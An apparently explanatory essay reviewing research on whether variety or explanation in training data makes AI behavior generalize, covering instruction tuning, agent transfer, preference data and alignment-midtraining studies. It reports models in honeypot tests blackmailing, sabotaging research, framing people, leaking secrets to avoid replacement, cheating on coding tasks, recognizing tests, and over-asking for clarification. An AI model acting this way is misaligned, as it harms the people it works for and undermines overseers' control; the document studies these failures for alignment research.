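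The other test seems to favor variety much more strongly. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a narrow dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and replaced part of it with OpenOrca, a broad set of instructions. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Training data | All benchmarks | Instruction following | All except instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 narrow | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
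| 10,000 narrow, 10,000 broad | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 narrow | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 70,000 narrow, 10,000 broad | 46.1 | 40.8 | 51.9 |

Across all benchmarks combined, 20,000 mixed examples beat 80,000 narrow ones. But the advantage comes entirely from instruction following, which here means obeying precise requests about the form of an answer. On everything else, the larger narrow set scores 2.6 points higher, and when both sets have 80,000 examples, they score nearly the same.

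The broad data probably helped mostly because it supplied a skill that the narrow data lacked. This supports covering the skills a model will need, but it is weaker evidence that variety improves behavior in areas that none of the data covers.

### How far does the number of tasks take you?

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction. The early collections grew quickly. Google's FLAN had 62 tasks in 2021. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Later that year, Chung and colleagues at Google used a collection of about 1,800 tasks, which *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) analyzed and released.

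These counts are rough. Longpre and colleagues count 62 tasks in the prompt collection behind T0, another model from 2021, while Wang and colleagues count 176. Deciding where one situation ends and the next begins is evidently a problem for ordinary language tasks too.

Wang and colleagues set aside whole types of task for testing, which is stricter than setting aside individual tasks. They also removed training tasks that shared a source dataset with a test task. They then trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the remaining 757 English tasks. On 119 unseen tasks, it scored 9.9 points higher than OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on a measure of how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. They concluded that task diversity and model size both matter for transfer.

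Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of 8 to 1,836 tasks. Scores on tasks included in every training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. To measure transfer, they used MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects that was not part of the training. MMLU scores kept rising up to all 1,836 tasks for every model except the smallest.

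The rise was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same amount. Going from 918 tasks to 1,836 helped about as much as going from 8 to 16. If the trend continued, a second gain as large as the one between 8 and 1,836 tasks would require over 400,000 tasks. The rise had no sudden jump like the one at 400 rewriting rules, possibly because a pretrained model already has many of the skills and improves at them one by one.

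The same paper contains a strong argument against judging a training collection by its number of tasks. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on several collections of tasks. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the model trained on FLAN's 62 tasks scored 41.4 on MMLU and 28.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 25 times as many tasks, scored 35.6 and 10.4.

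Some of the team's other changes mattered as much as adding tasks. Leaving out inverted tasks, in which the model might get an answer and have to write the question, lowered the MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7, and leaving out the balancing of data sources lowered it to 45.4. Inverting tasks also adds variety, and it seems to be an effective method that takes little effort. Longpre and colleagues warn that going beyond 1,800 tasks may not help unless developers also attend to diversity and quality.

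Later work gave developers more reasons to consider more than the number of examples. LIMA, a model fine-tuned on about a thousand selected examples, suggested that a small set could be effective. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that results from preference training did not rise steadily with more data, so the developers fixed the budget and adjusted the mix of prompts. Near-uniform random sampling of 100,000 examples was already hard to beat, and adding more coding prompts made coding scores worse. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), shifting the prompts toward mathematics and coding did not improve overall performance, and neither did adding those prompts to the full original set. It seems hard to predict even whether a change in the mixture will help or hurt, so developers have to test each one.

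### What agents carry over to new domains

Reinforcement learning allows a more demanding test, because agents can move to an environment with different tools and rules. An environment here is a set of tasks plus the tools, instructions and grader used with them. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different things: collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building environments with new rules.

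Skills transfer well between tasks with the same rules. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for facts about one fictional world. The agents did about as well in new worlds of the same form, including one ten times larger. The new worlds shared no facts with the training data, so the agents had learned how to search rather than memorized the answers.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found strong transfer of this kind. Training an agent on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, raised its score on hard tasks there from 17.4 to 77.5.

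Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The five environments were WebShop, a search-based question-answering task, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model in each one separately and tested it in the rest. Scores rose by an average of about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the other four.

That small average combines large effects in both directions. Training on question answering raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, since both tasks depend on good searches. Training in BabyAI, the grid world, lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the agent apparently came to depend on the list. An alignment training set could have a similar weakness if every scenario listed the ethical options.

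In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) took a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, trained it with RL in one of four environments at a time, and tested it in the other three. Scores fell in all twelve combinations of training and test environment. When they started from a version without the supervised fine-tuning, scores fell in four of six combinations.

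The models' starting points may explain part of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' original model scored close to zero in two environments, so the team gave it some training there before the main experiment, which meant their models had recently learned skills that they could then lose.

Liu and colleagues also found two properties of a training environment that went with better transfer: how much information the agent has to read at each step and how many steps it needs. They measured these by the average length of an observation and the average number of steps per attempt, counting a failed attempt as 50 steps.

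| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Rank for transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld (laboratory experiments) | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Realism did not predict transfer. Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, came second, and the household simulation came last. With only four environments, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, and Liu and colleagues call it indicative rather than conclusive.

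They therefore tested one of the properties directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in about half of the training attempts, for instance that a wall was blue. Compared with ordinary training, this raised total scores in the other environments by 6 to 43 percent, depending on the environment and the starting model. This test is better evidence than the ranking, and it agrees with the rewriting experiment, where irrelevant variation in the strings also helped.

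Still, the agent scored lower than it had before RL in 14 of the 15 tests, so the added text mostly limited the damage from narrow training and rarely made the agent better at anything new.

Fine-tuning on more environments can also make a model more likely to lose skills the data didn't cover during later training. The preparatory fine-tuning included data from WebShop, SciWorld and the household simulation but none from Sokoban. After RL in WebShop, the prepared model's household score had fallen by 22 percent, compared with 58 percent for the unprepared model. But the prepared model's Sokoban score fell by 36 percent, while the unprepared model's rose slightly. If alignment training works similarly, adding many privacy dilemmas to the data could make the model's handling of some other issue less stable.

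Xi and colleagues trained agents in two environments, one after the other. Training in BabyAI after the crafting game cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. The order also mattered. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then on question answering scored 15.6 points higher in the crafting game than agents that trained in the reverse order.

The team also trained agents on a mixture of all five environments. These agents did well in all five, roughly matching agents trained on them in sequence. But no environment was held out for testing, so the result shows that one model can learn all five, not whether the mixture helps with a sixth.

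### More prompts or more responses

In preference data, each prompt comes with ranked responses, so a developer with a fixed budget of labels can collect more prompts or more responses to each prompt. Adding prompts is the closest equivalent to raising I, although many prompts can describe the same situation.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found that adding responses per prompt helped more than adding prompts. They used a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and kept the total at 48,000 responses. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, scored by a reward model.

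| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Score after training on full rankings | Score after SFT on the top response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24,000 | 2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 57.5 | 56.1 |

GPT-4, acting as a judge, also preferred the models trained on more responses per prompt. Song and colleagues suggest that a few prompts are enough to activate what the model learned in pretraining, while more responses give it a clearer signal about quality.

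Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the opposite for reward models. They varied the number of mathematics questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions per question. A dataset of 55,000 items, for example, could be all 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each, or an eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each. At equal dataset sizes, reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking out good solutions to new problems.

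Two reports on training large models also favor more prompts. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) started with 64,000 prompts, each with four responses. Forming more pairs from the same responses expanded the dataset to 383,000 pairs but didn't improve the average score, while adding new prompts did. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, found that generating fresh responses to repeated prompts didn't reliably help either, and it recommends diverse, unique prompts.

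These results conflict less than they seem to, because each experiment uses extra responses differently. In Song and colleagues' SFT runs, the model trained only on the best response to each prompt, so more candidates meant a better example to copy. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of two responses is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03. Moving from two candidates to four therefore halved the number of prompts but gave the model noticeably better answers to train on. The variance formula for a fixed budget leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the learner averages its examples rather than picking the best one.

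In Tulu 3, the extra pairs contained no new text, so they could only add comparisons between existing responses. Hou and colleagues' reward model had to score solutions to unfamiliar problems, and more solutions to the same problems provide little information about other kinds of mathematics.

Song and colleagues' result also has limits. The team added two of the four responses using language models without alignment training, and a reward model rather than people ranked all four. The reward model that scored the final results came from the same project as the first, so it may have shared some of the same biases, although GPT-4's agreement makes this less of a concern. More importantly for transfer, the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. The experiment therefore shows how to improve answers to familiar kinds of request, where the number of distinct prompts would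 be expected to matter least.

The balance shifts again when the model generates its own responses during RL. Hou and colleagues found that sampling four responses per prompt instead of one brought most of the benefit, and further increases helped less. Sampling sixteen made the model worse on a test of general chat quality. Adding more prompts didn't help much. The team had over 200,000, but scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly early in training and then leveled off, even though the reward kept increasing. Extra responses here require computing time rather than human labels, so the result doesn't directly show how to split a labeling budget.

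Labels don't all cost the same in practice. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes an alignment dataset with 2,243 prompts and 5,386 preference pairs. Nearly 96 percent of the prompts have one accepted response, usually paired with two or three rejected ones. In 91 percent of the pairs, an expert wrote the accepted response. Expert answers cost much more than bad ones, which models can produce almost for free. For data like this, it makes sense to use several rejected responses per prompt and have the experts write answers for new situations.

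### Herd's case for broader alignment data

Most of these experiments measure skill, but Seth Herd applies the argument to behavior in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026). He thinks developers rely too heavily on ordinary chats and small agentic tasks to teach models how to behave when the stakes are high, and he proposes training on high-stakes decisions directly.

In one of Herd's scenarios, a user argues convincingly that a model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realizes it could steer the people around it toward a world that nearly everyone would prefer. Developers would generate many such scenarios and vary the setting, length and details of each. Herd expects a small proportion of this data could help without doing much harm to the rest of training.

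He explains the idea with a program that learns to recognize forks. If it trains on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls between familiar cases. A fork with two tines falls outside the training range in a respect that matters, so the program may well get it wrong. Adding images from more camera angles won't fix that. The developer has to include such edge cases and decide beforehand how to classify them. For a model's conduct, this means varying both the decisions and the irrelevant details around them, which fits the rewriting results well.

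Herd also describes a way the plan could backfire. Suppose most of a model's training rewards it for seeking power, and a final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A capable model might notice the conflict and decide that it had been wrong about its goals. Training on more scenarios with the same conclusion wouldn't remove the conflict.

One commenter on the post thought that Anthropic had already tried something very similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model mainly became better at recognizing tests. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired. He suggested that the examples might have been too few and too similar in form, so more varied contexts could help. That may be right, but almost any failure of broad training could be explained by saying that it wasn't broad enough. The explanation would need a prediction of how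 much variety is enough.

Another commenter asked where the good examples would come from. If a process can reliably produce the right action in unfamiliar situations, a developer could use that process directly. If it can't, the data may only repeat obvious lessons from human writing. Herd answered that training on the examples is more efficient than running the process every time, and that it builds the behavior into the model instead of relying on a prompt the model might not follow. This answers the point about using the process directly better than the point about data quality, because efficient training doesn't help if the examples are shallow.

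A third objection is that nobody knows which dimensions to broaden. In the fork example one can count tines, but text has no obvious equivalent, and it can vary in so many ways that covering even slightly more of the space might take vastly more data. Herd conceded that he doesn't know how to describe this space. He thinks models represent abstract qualities such as honesty, but may also represent narrower ones, such as honesty when someone can check. Varied examples would have to include cases that separate the two, so someone has to think of the distinction first. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because a larger budget wouldn't resolve it.

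The evidence for variety also falls short of what Herd needs. In the rewriting experiment, the prompt contains the new rule and the model only has to apply it. Instruction tuning is similar, since the prompt describes the new task. But when a user asks for help with a forged signature, the prompt doesn't supply the rule against forgery, so the model has to apply its own standard and may have to refuse. Getting better at following unfamiliar instructions could even make this harder, because some unfamiliar instructions are harmful.

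Developers can narrow the gap by writing a policy into the prompt, so that behaving well partly means following instructions. This works only to the extent that the policy anticipates the situation and the model can tell how the policy applies. Developers can also include the policy and the reasons for it in the training data.

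## The case for explanation: examples that say why a response is right

A demonstration of good behavior can fit several rules that the model might learn from it. The response that advises against forging the landlord's signature fits a rule against deceiving people, a narrower rule against faking documents, or just a habit of sending tenants to the housing office. On the view that explanation drives transfer, developers can remove much of this ambiguity by including the reasons in the training data. A modest number of well-explained examples could then teach the model more than a large number without explanations.

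Kutasov and colleagues hold a moderate form of this view. Their impression from work on Anthropic's Claude models is that demonstrations alone are often insufficient, that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better, and that doing both works best. They also consider diverse data essential.

### Same scenarios, better reasons

The work began with the finding that Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's honeypot evaluations. The team traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on expectations from pretraining, including those it picked up from science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

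They first tried training on scenarios much like the tests, such as ones where an assistant could sabotage a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average misalignment rate on three honeypot evaluations (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

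The team then kept the type of scenario but changed how Claude wrote the responses. They added instructions to its system prompt, for example to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model had to learn to respond this way without them. With the best set of instructions, misalignment fell to about 3 percent. This dataset had about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the same as the first. Enlarging it to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1 percent.

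In both datasets the assistant declines to cheat, but the reasoning it writes before declining differs. In the propeller scenario, written without the extra instructions, the assistant mostly weighs its goals and then rejects sabotage in a sentence. In the donor-materials scenario, written with them, it explains why changing the performance data would be falsification, and plans to document the unfair comparison and object through proper channels. All of this reasoning is in the visible answer because the team turned off the model's separate private reasoning. Even the weaker responses contain some reasons, so the experiment compares limited explanations with more thorough ones.

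### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training on three million tokens of the difficult-advice set, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises, matched the result from 85 million tokens of honeypots. It also produced the best score for overall misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct.

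Claude generated the set in stages:

1. From the constitution and a summary of the worrying behavior, it listed relevant principles.
2. For each principle it proposed types of prompt, then a scenario to test the principle, then the system prompt and user message.
3. It reviewed each prompt and rewrote it to be more realistic, for instance by removing users who introduce themselves by name.
4. It drafted a response with instructions to follow the relevant part of the constitution.
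5. A fresh copy of Claude read the whole exchange next to that part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

In one sample, the security architect of a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses cut more than 10 percent of network capacity without human approval. Attacks now move faster than the analysts can, but an earlier automated response left 47,000 customers without power. The response declines to name a new threshold, because that choice belongs to the people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It then suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it, such as agreeing on responses to known attacks in advance. The chat teaches a reason for keeping humans in charge that also applies to an AI facing shutdown, even though the chat has nothing to do with blackmail.

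The team retrained the model on versions of the set with one stage left out.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment on honeypots |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary responses (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses with fuller ethical reasoning (30M tokens) | 3% |
| The same, enlarged (85M tokens) | 1% |
| Difficult advice (3M tokens) | 1% |
| Difficult advice without the rewriting of prompts | 2% |
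| Difficult advice without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

Leaving out the rewriting of prompts made no clear difference. Leaving out the final rewriting of responses removed nearly the whole benefit.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Training on single-turn advice chats improved the model's behavior on all four of the team's safety tests, which included tool use and long conversations with an adversarial partner. The team also concluded that the critique and rewriting stage is most worth spending money on. This is useful confirmation from another company and model, though the team didn't compare explained responses with unexplained ones.

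### What these results say about counting situations

On these tests, lack of variety wasn't the main reason the first attempt failed. The honeypots in its ten thousand transcripts all resembled one another, so a supporter of variety could attribute the 15 percent figure to too few distinct situations. But the same narrow scenarios with better responses gave 3 percent.

The success of the advice set is harder to interpret. If the published sample is typical in length, 3 million tokens is only two or three thousand chats, so fewer examples did better. But the advice set also differed from the honeypots in the range of its situations, the quality of its responses, and who faced the dilemma. Any of these differences could explain its better score on the broader assessment. The team varied diversity separately only in an RL experiment that added unused tools and more varied system prompts to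 the same requests.

The ablation of the final rewriting is cleaner because the situations stay the same. Without that stage, a model trained on a broad set of dilemmas with reasonable first-draft answers scored 19 percent, barely better than with no training. The number of situations can't explain the difference between that score and the 1 percent reached with rewriting. But the ablation doesn't prove that the explanations made the difference, since a rewriter told to follow the constitution more closely may also have changed the advice. To separate the effect of explanations from that of the number of situations, someone would have to train on narrow and broad sets of situations, each with and without explanations, and keep the recommended actions identical.

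Narrow training may have left a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best. A near-zero blackmail rate also doesn't mean a model is safe in general. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other kinds of misconduct in simulated deployments of newer models, including Opus 4.5 and its successors.

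Google DeepMind's team found a different problem with repetition when they wrote many examples to teach their model to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the model began asking for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?". They think a model given enough data of the form "if X, then Y" can fit it more easily by learning "always Y". So even when each example has a good reason for the behavior, training evidently also needs examples where the behavior would be wrong.

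### Is it the reason that helps?

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of stated reasons on small models, where they could change one thing at a time. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, and asked it other kinds of question, such as requests for gift ideas. It boxed only 10.3 percent of those answers. When every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5 percent.

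The situations were the same in both cases, so the effect came from the one added sentence, and more mathematics problems probably wouldn't have produced it. The rate was 97.4 percent even when the team excluded the boxed text from the training signal, so the effect didn't depend on training on the box itself. The added sentence probably works because the model learns to write it and then continues consistently with it.

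In one control, however, an irrelevant opening sentence, which said only that the question came from a larger set, also raised the rate to 62.5 percent. Other filler sentences gave rates between 21.5 and 62.5 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. No filler matched the real sentence, so content clearly matters, but a good part of the improvement can come from something else. The real sentence also states a policy without giving a reason for boxing anything, so the experiment is more direct evidence for stating the rule than for explaining it.

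Their test on animal welfare is closer to moral explanation. One set of responses to everyday questions about food, pets or pest control gave reasons based on animal suffering. A second set made the same recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the first set showed more concern for animals in new questions, as the explanation view predicts. But the judge scored how much concern a response showed, and a model trained to mention animal suffering will do well on that measure whether or not it would act differently.

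### Documents and stories

Training data can include explanations outside of answers to users. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, including blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, some of them critical of it. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A story can give a character's reasons and doubts at length, which would look odd in a reply to a user.

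Training on a large set of such documents, with an emphasis on stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though almost none of this material resembled the test. The stories weren't written around blackmail, and many showed the AI setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents lowered misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure and mixture.

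The 19 percent figure isn't comparable with the 1 percent from the advice set, because it covers blackmail alone and these models started from a base model that then received only general chat training. The document experiments also don't isolate the effect of explanation. Blackmail kept falling as the team enlarged the collection to 350 million tokens, but a larger collection contains more kinds of document as well as more reasons. The team is unsure which property of the stories matters, and thinks any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

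Models did remember the constitution less accurately when the team turned the same documents into questions and answers. The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches models to absorb facts from documents, whereas an assistant answering questions about unfamiliar material may look to the model like one that makes things up. Across the team's experimental models, those that knew the constitution better also tended to behave better. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully applied the description of Claude to themselves.

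### What demonstrations leave open

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of how documents can change what a model learns from examples. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. The team first trains a model on documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations. The first step is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

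In one illustration, a set of chats expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone who values affordable products would have these preferences, but so would someone who favors American products or just likes those cheeses. The chats are underspecified, meaning that they fit several rules that would lead to different choices in other situations.

Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on different documents. One set explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by loyalty to America. Both copies then trained on identical cheese chats. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so the chats strengthened the documents' effect.

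Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of why. If A and B are two rules that could explain the demonstrations, then

odds of A over B after training = odds before × P(demonstrations | A) / P(demonstrations | B)

Both rules predict the cheese chats equally well, so the fraction is 1 and training on them doesn't change the odds. Documents change the odds before that training. If they make affordability nine times as likely as loyalty to America, it remains nine times as likely after any number of cheese chats.

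A better-chosen demonstration could also distinguish the two rules. One chat that prefers a cheap French cheese to an expensive American one fits the first rule but not the second. Variety and explanation can therefore both exclude unintended rules. Variety does so only if the developer thinks of a case where the rules give different answers, whereas an explanation can cover cases nobody listed. A neural network doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the formula shows why a raw count of cheese chats is the wrong measure.

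### From cheese to self-preservation

The more serious test put a model in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about this kind of motive. It explains how fear of termination distorts judgment, why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust arguments that the end justifies the means, and how Buddhist ideas of impermanence might help it accept being replaced. The demonstrations were single-turn chats without tools.

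Training on documents and then demonstrations cut misalignment from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Training on demonstrations with written-out reasoning but no documents lowered it to 48 and 14 percent, respectively. The test situation took a new form, since the training chats had no tools and no hidden temptation, but its theme was familiar because the spec addressed self-preservation directly.

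Lost ability doesn't explain the improvement in Li and colleagues' models, at least for the fine-tuning stage. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the training lowered the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and a less capable agent might do less harm for that reason alone. But when De la Fuente and Conmy repeated the fine-tuning stage and mixed in ordinary answers written by the model itself, most of the lost ability returned and misalignment stayed low.

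Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models without the documents needed 10 to 60 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misalignment without any documents. On this test, the documents mostly reduced the number of demonstrations needed, although a harder test might show a benefit that demonstrations alone can't match.

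The same team directly compared explaining rules with adding more of them. They wrote a spec with five rules, a second version that explained the values behind each rule, and a third, as long as the second, that divided each rule into many specific subrules. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the bare rules. Explanations did more than subrules to reduce how often models misused their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. These results fit the idea that explanations and more detailed coverage both reduce the number of rules a model could mistakenly learn.

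### When demonstrations contradict the explanation

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how firmly documents fix a model's motives. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

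When the team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with ones that favored profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

The percentage somewhat overstates the fragility, because the other 98 percent of the examples fit both motives and so gave no information about which one to adopt. Every example that did distinguish them favored profit. In terms of the formula, suppose the documents make the charter nine times as likely as profit, and each rule predicts a choice correctly 95 percent of the time. A single contrary example then divides the odds by 19, which lowers the probability of the charter from 90 to 32 percent, and a second lowers it to about 2 percent. A learner that gave any weight to its demonstrations would therefore favor profit long before the 164th contrary example.

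The practical warning still applies, since real training data contains mistakes and tasks that reward results over principles. Developers might also miss the change, because both models endorsed the charter at about the same rate when the team asked about it in a chat. Google DeepMind similarly found that its early midtrained models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

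Baines and colleagues also tested the main promise of explanation, that it carries over to behavior no one has demonstrated. They fine-tuned on examples that required five of the charter's seven clauses and tested the other two, which the model knew only from documents. The documents raised correct use of these two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. In a second setting that used an invented version of Python, use of rules that appeared only in the documents declined during fine-tuning.

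These numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes to describe good behavior once and let the model work out the rest. But the rules were partly arbitrary. For example, the charter breaks some ties by a crew's registry rank, which a model couldn't work out from moral understanding. Explanation should help most where a rule follows from a purpose the model can understand, and neither setting is a good test of that. The team also ran most conditions only once.

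### OpenAI's negative result

Two further studies used documents about AI behavior in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that included about 1 percent synthetic stories and articles. In these, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, takes the aligned action, and has some reason for rejecting the alternative. The team generated about 2,800 such documents for each of 2,671 test questions, so I × S is 2,671 × 2,800, or about 7.5 million documents.

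Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The documents reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. On 1,503 questions for which the team had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the models hadn't just memorized answers to particular dilemmas. After further chat and preference training, a model with the documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 34 percent for a model without them. But the tests only measured choices between two written options, which is very different from resisting a temptation that comes up in the middle of a task.

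OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, examined that limitation. The researchers trained a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. A second copy got the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third got neither kind. The researchers then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar problems, but no safety training.

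The documents had less effect on tests that were less like them. On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents. On seven tests in chat form, including honesty in realistic conversations and compliance with OpenAI's own spec, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agentic tests for covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

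### Do the findings conflict?

The studies differ in what the documents contained, what training came afterwards, and how the researchers tested the result.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Result away from the documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing the aligned action | General chat and preference training, with some safety data | Tested only on two-choice questions |
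| OpenAI | The same collection | Reasoning training without safety data | Little consistent effect in chat, none on average for agents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories in its spirit | General chat data | Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent |
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it | Demonstrations of that spec | Agentic misalignment fell from 68 to 5 and from 54 to 7 percent |

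OpenAI's documents gave reasons for individual choices by various fictional AIs. The Anthropic documents instead described the model itself and set out one connected body of principles. OpenAI names documents about a model's own spec as an option it hadn't tried, so its result provides little evidence about them.

Later training may be just as important. Li and colleagues followed the documents with demonstrations of the same values, and found that documents alone had a much weaker effect than the two combined. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents by themselves, so its result is closer to Li and colleagues' documents-only condition, where the effect was also weaker. The training method matters too. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, the advantage from the charter documents was 34 percent after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples and only 8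 percent after RL on the same task.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitution documents lasted through RL, but the RL rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. Unrelated training can remove the benefit. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one small model on about 3,000 documents that favored compassion toward animals and another on a set of questions and answers with similar content. The first model scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals and the second scored 40 percent, although the first had also been trained on 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage was gone after 5,000 unrelated fine-tuning examples.

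De la Fuente and Conmy found that explanatory documents seem to slow the loss of a model's improvement during later training, but don't prevent it. They continued training two of Li and colleagues' models on harmless general examples. At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88 percent of its improvement, while the one also trained on the documents had lost 39 percent. They ran each condition once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

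The two companies' tests overlap only on blackmail, where their results partly agree. OpenAI's chat tests included a blackmail scenario adapted from the one behind Anthropic's research, and the copy trained on aligned documents did better on it than the copy trained on misaligned ones. If OpenAI had tested only blackmail, its results might have looked like a modest success. Anthropic's broader assessment shows that its own results aren't limited to blackmail, but neither company ran the other's full set of tests.

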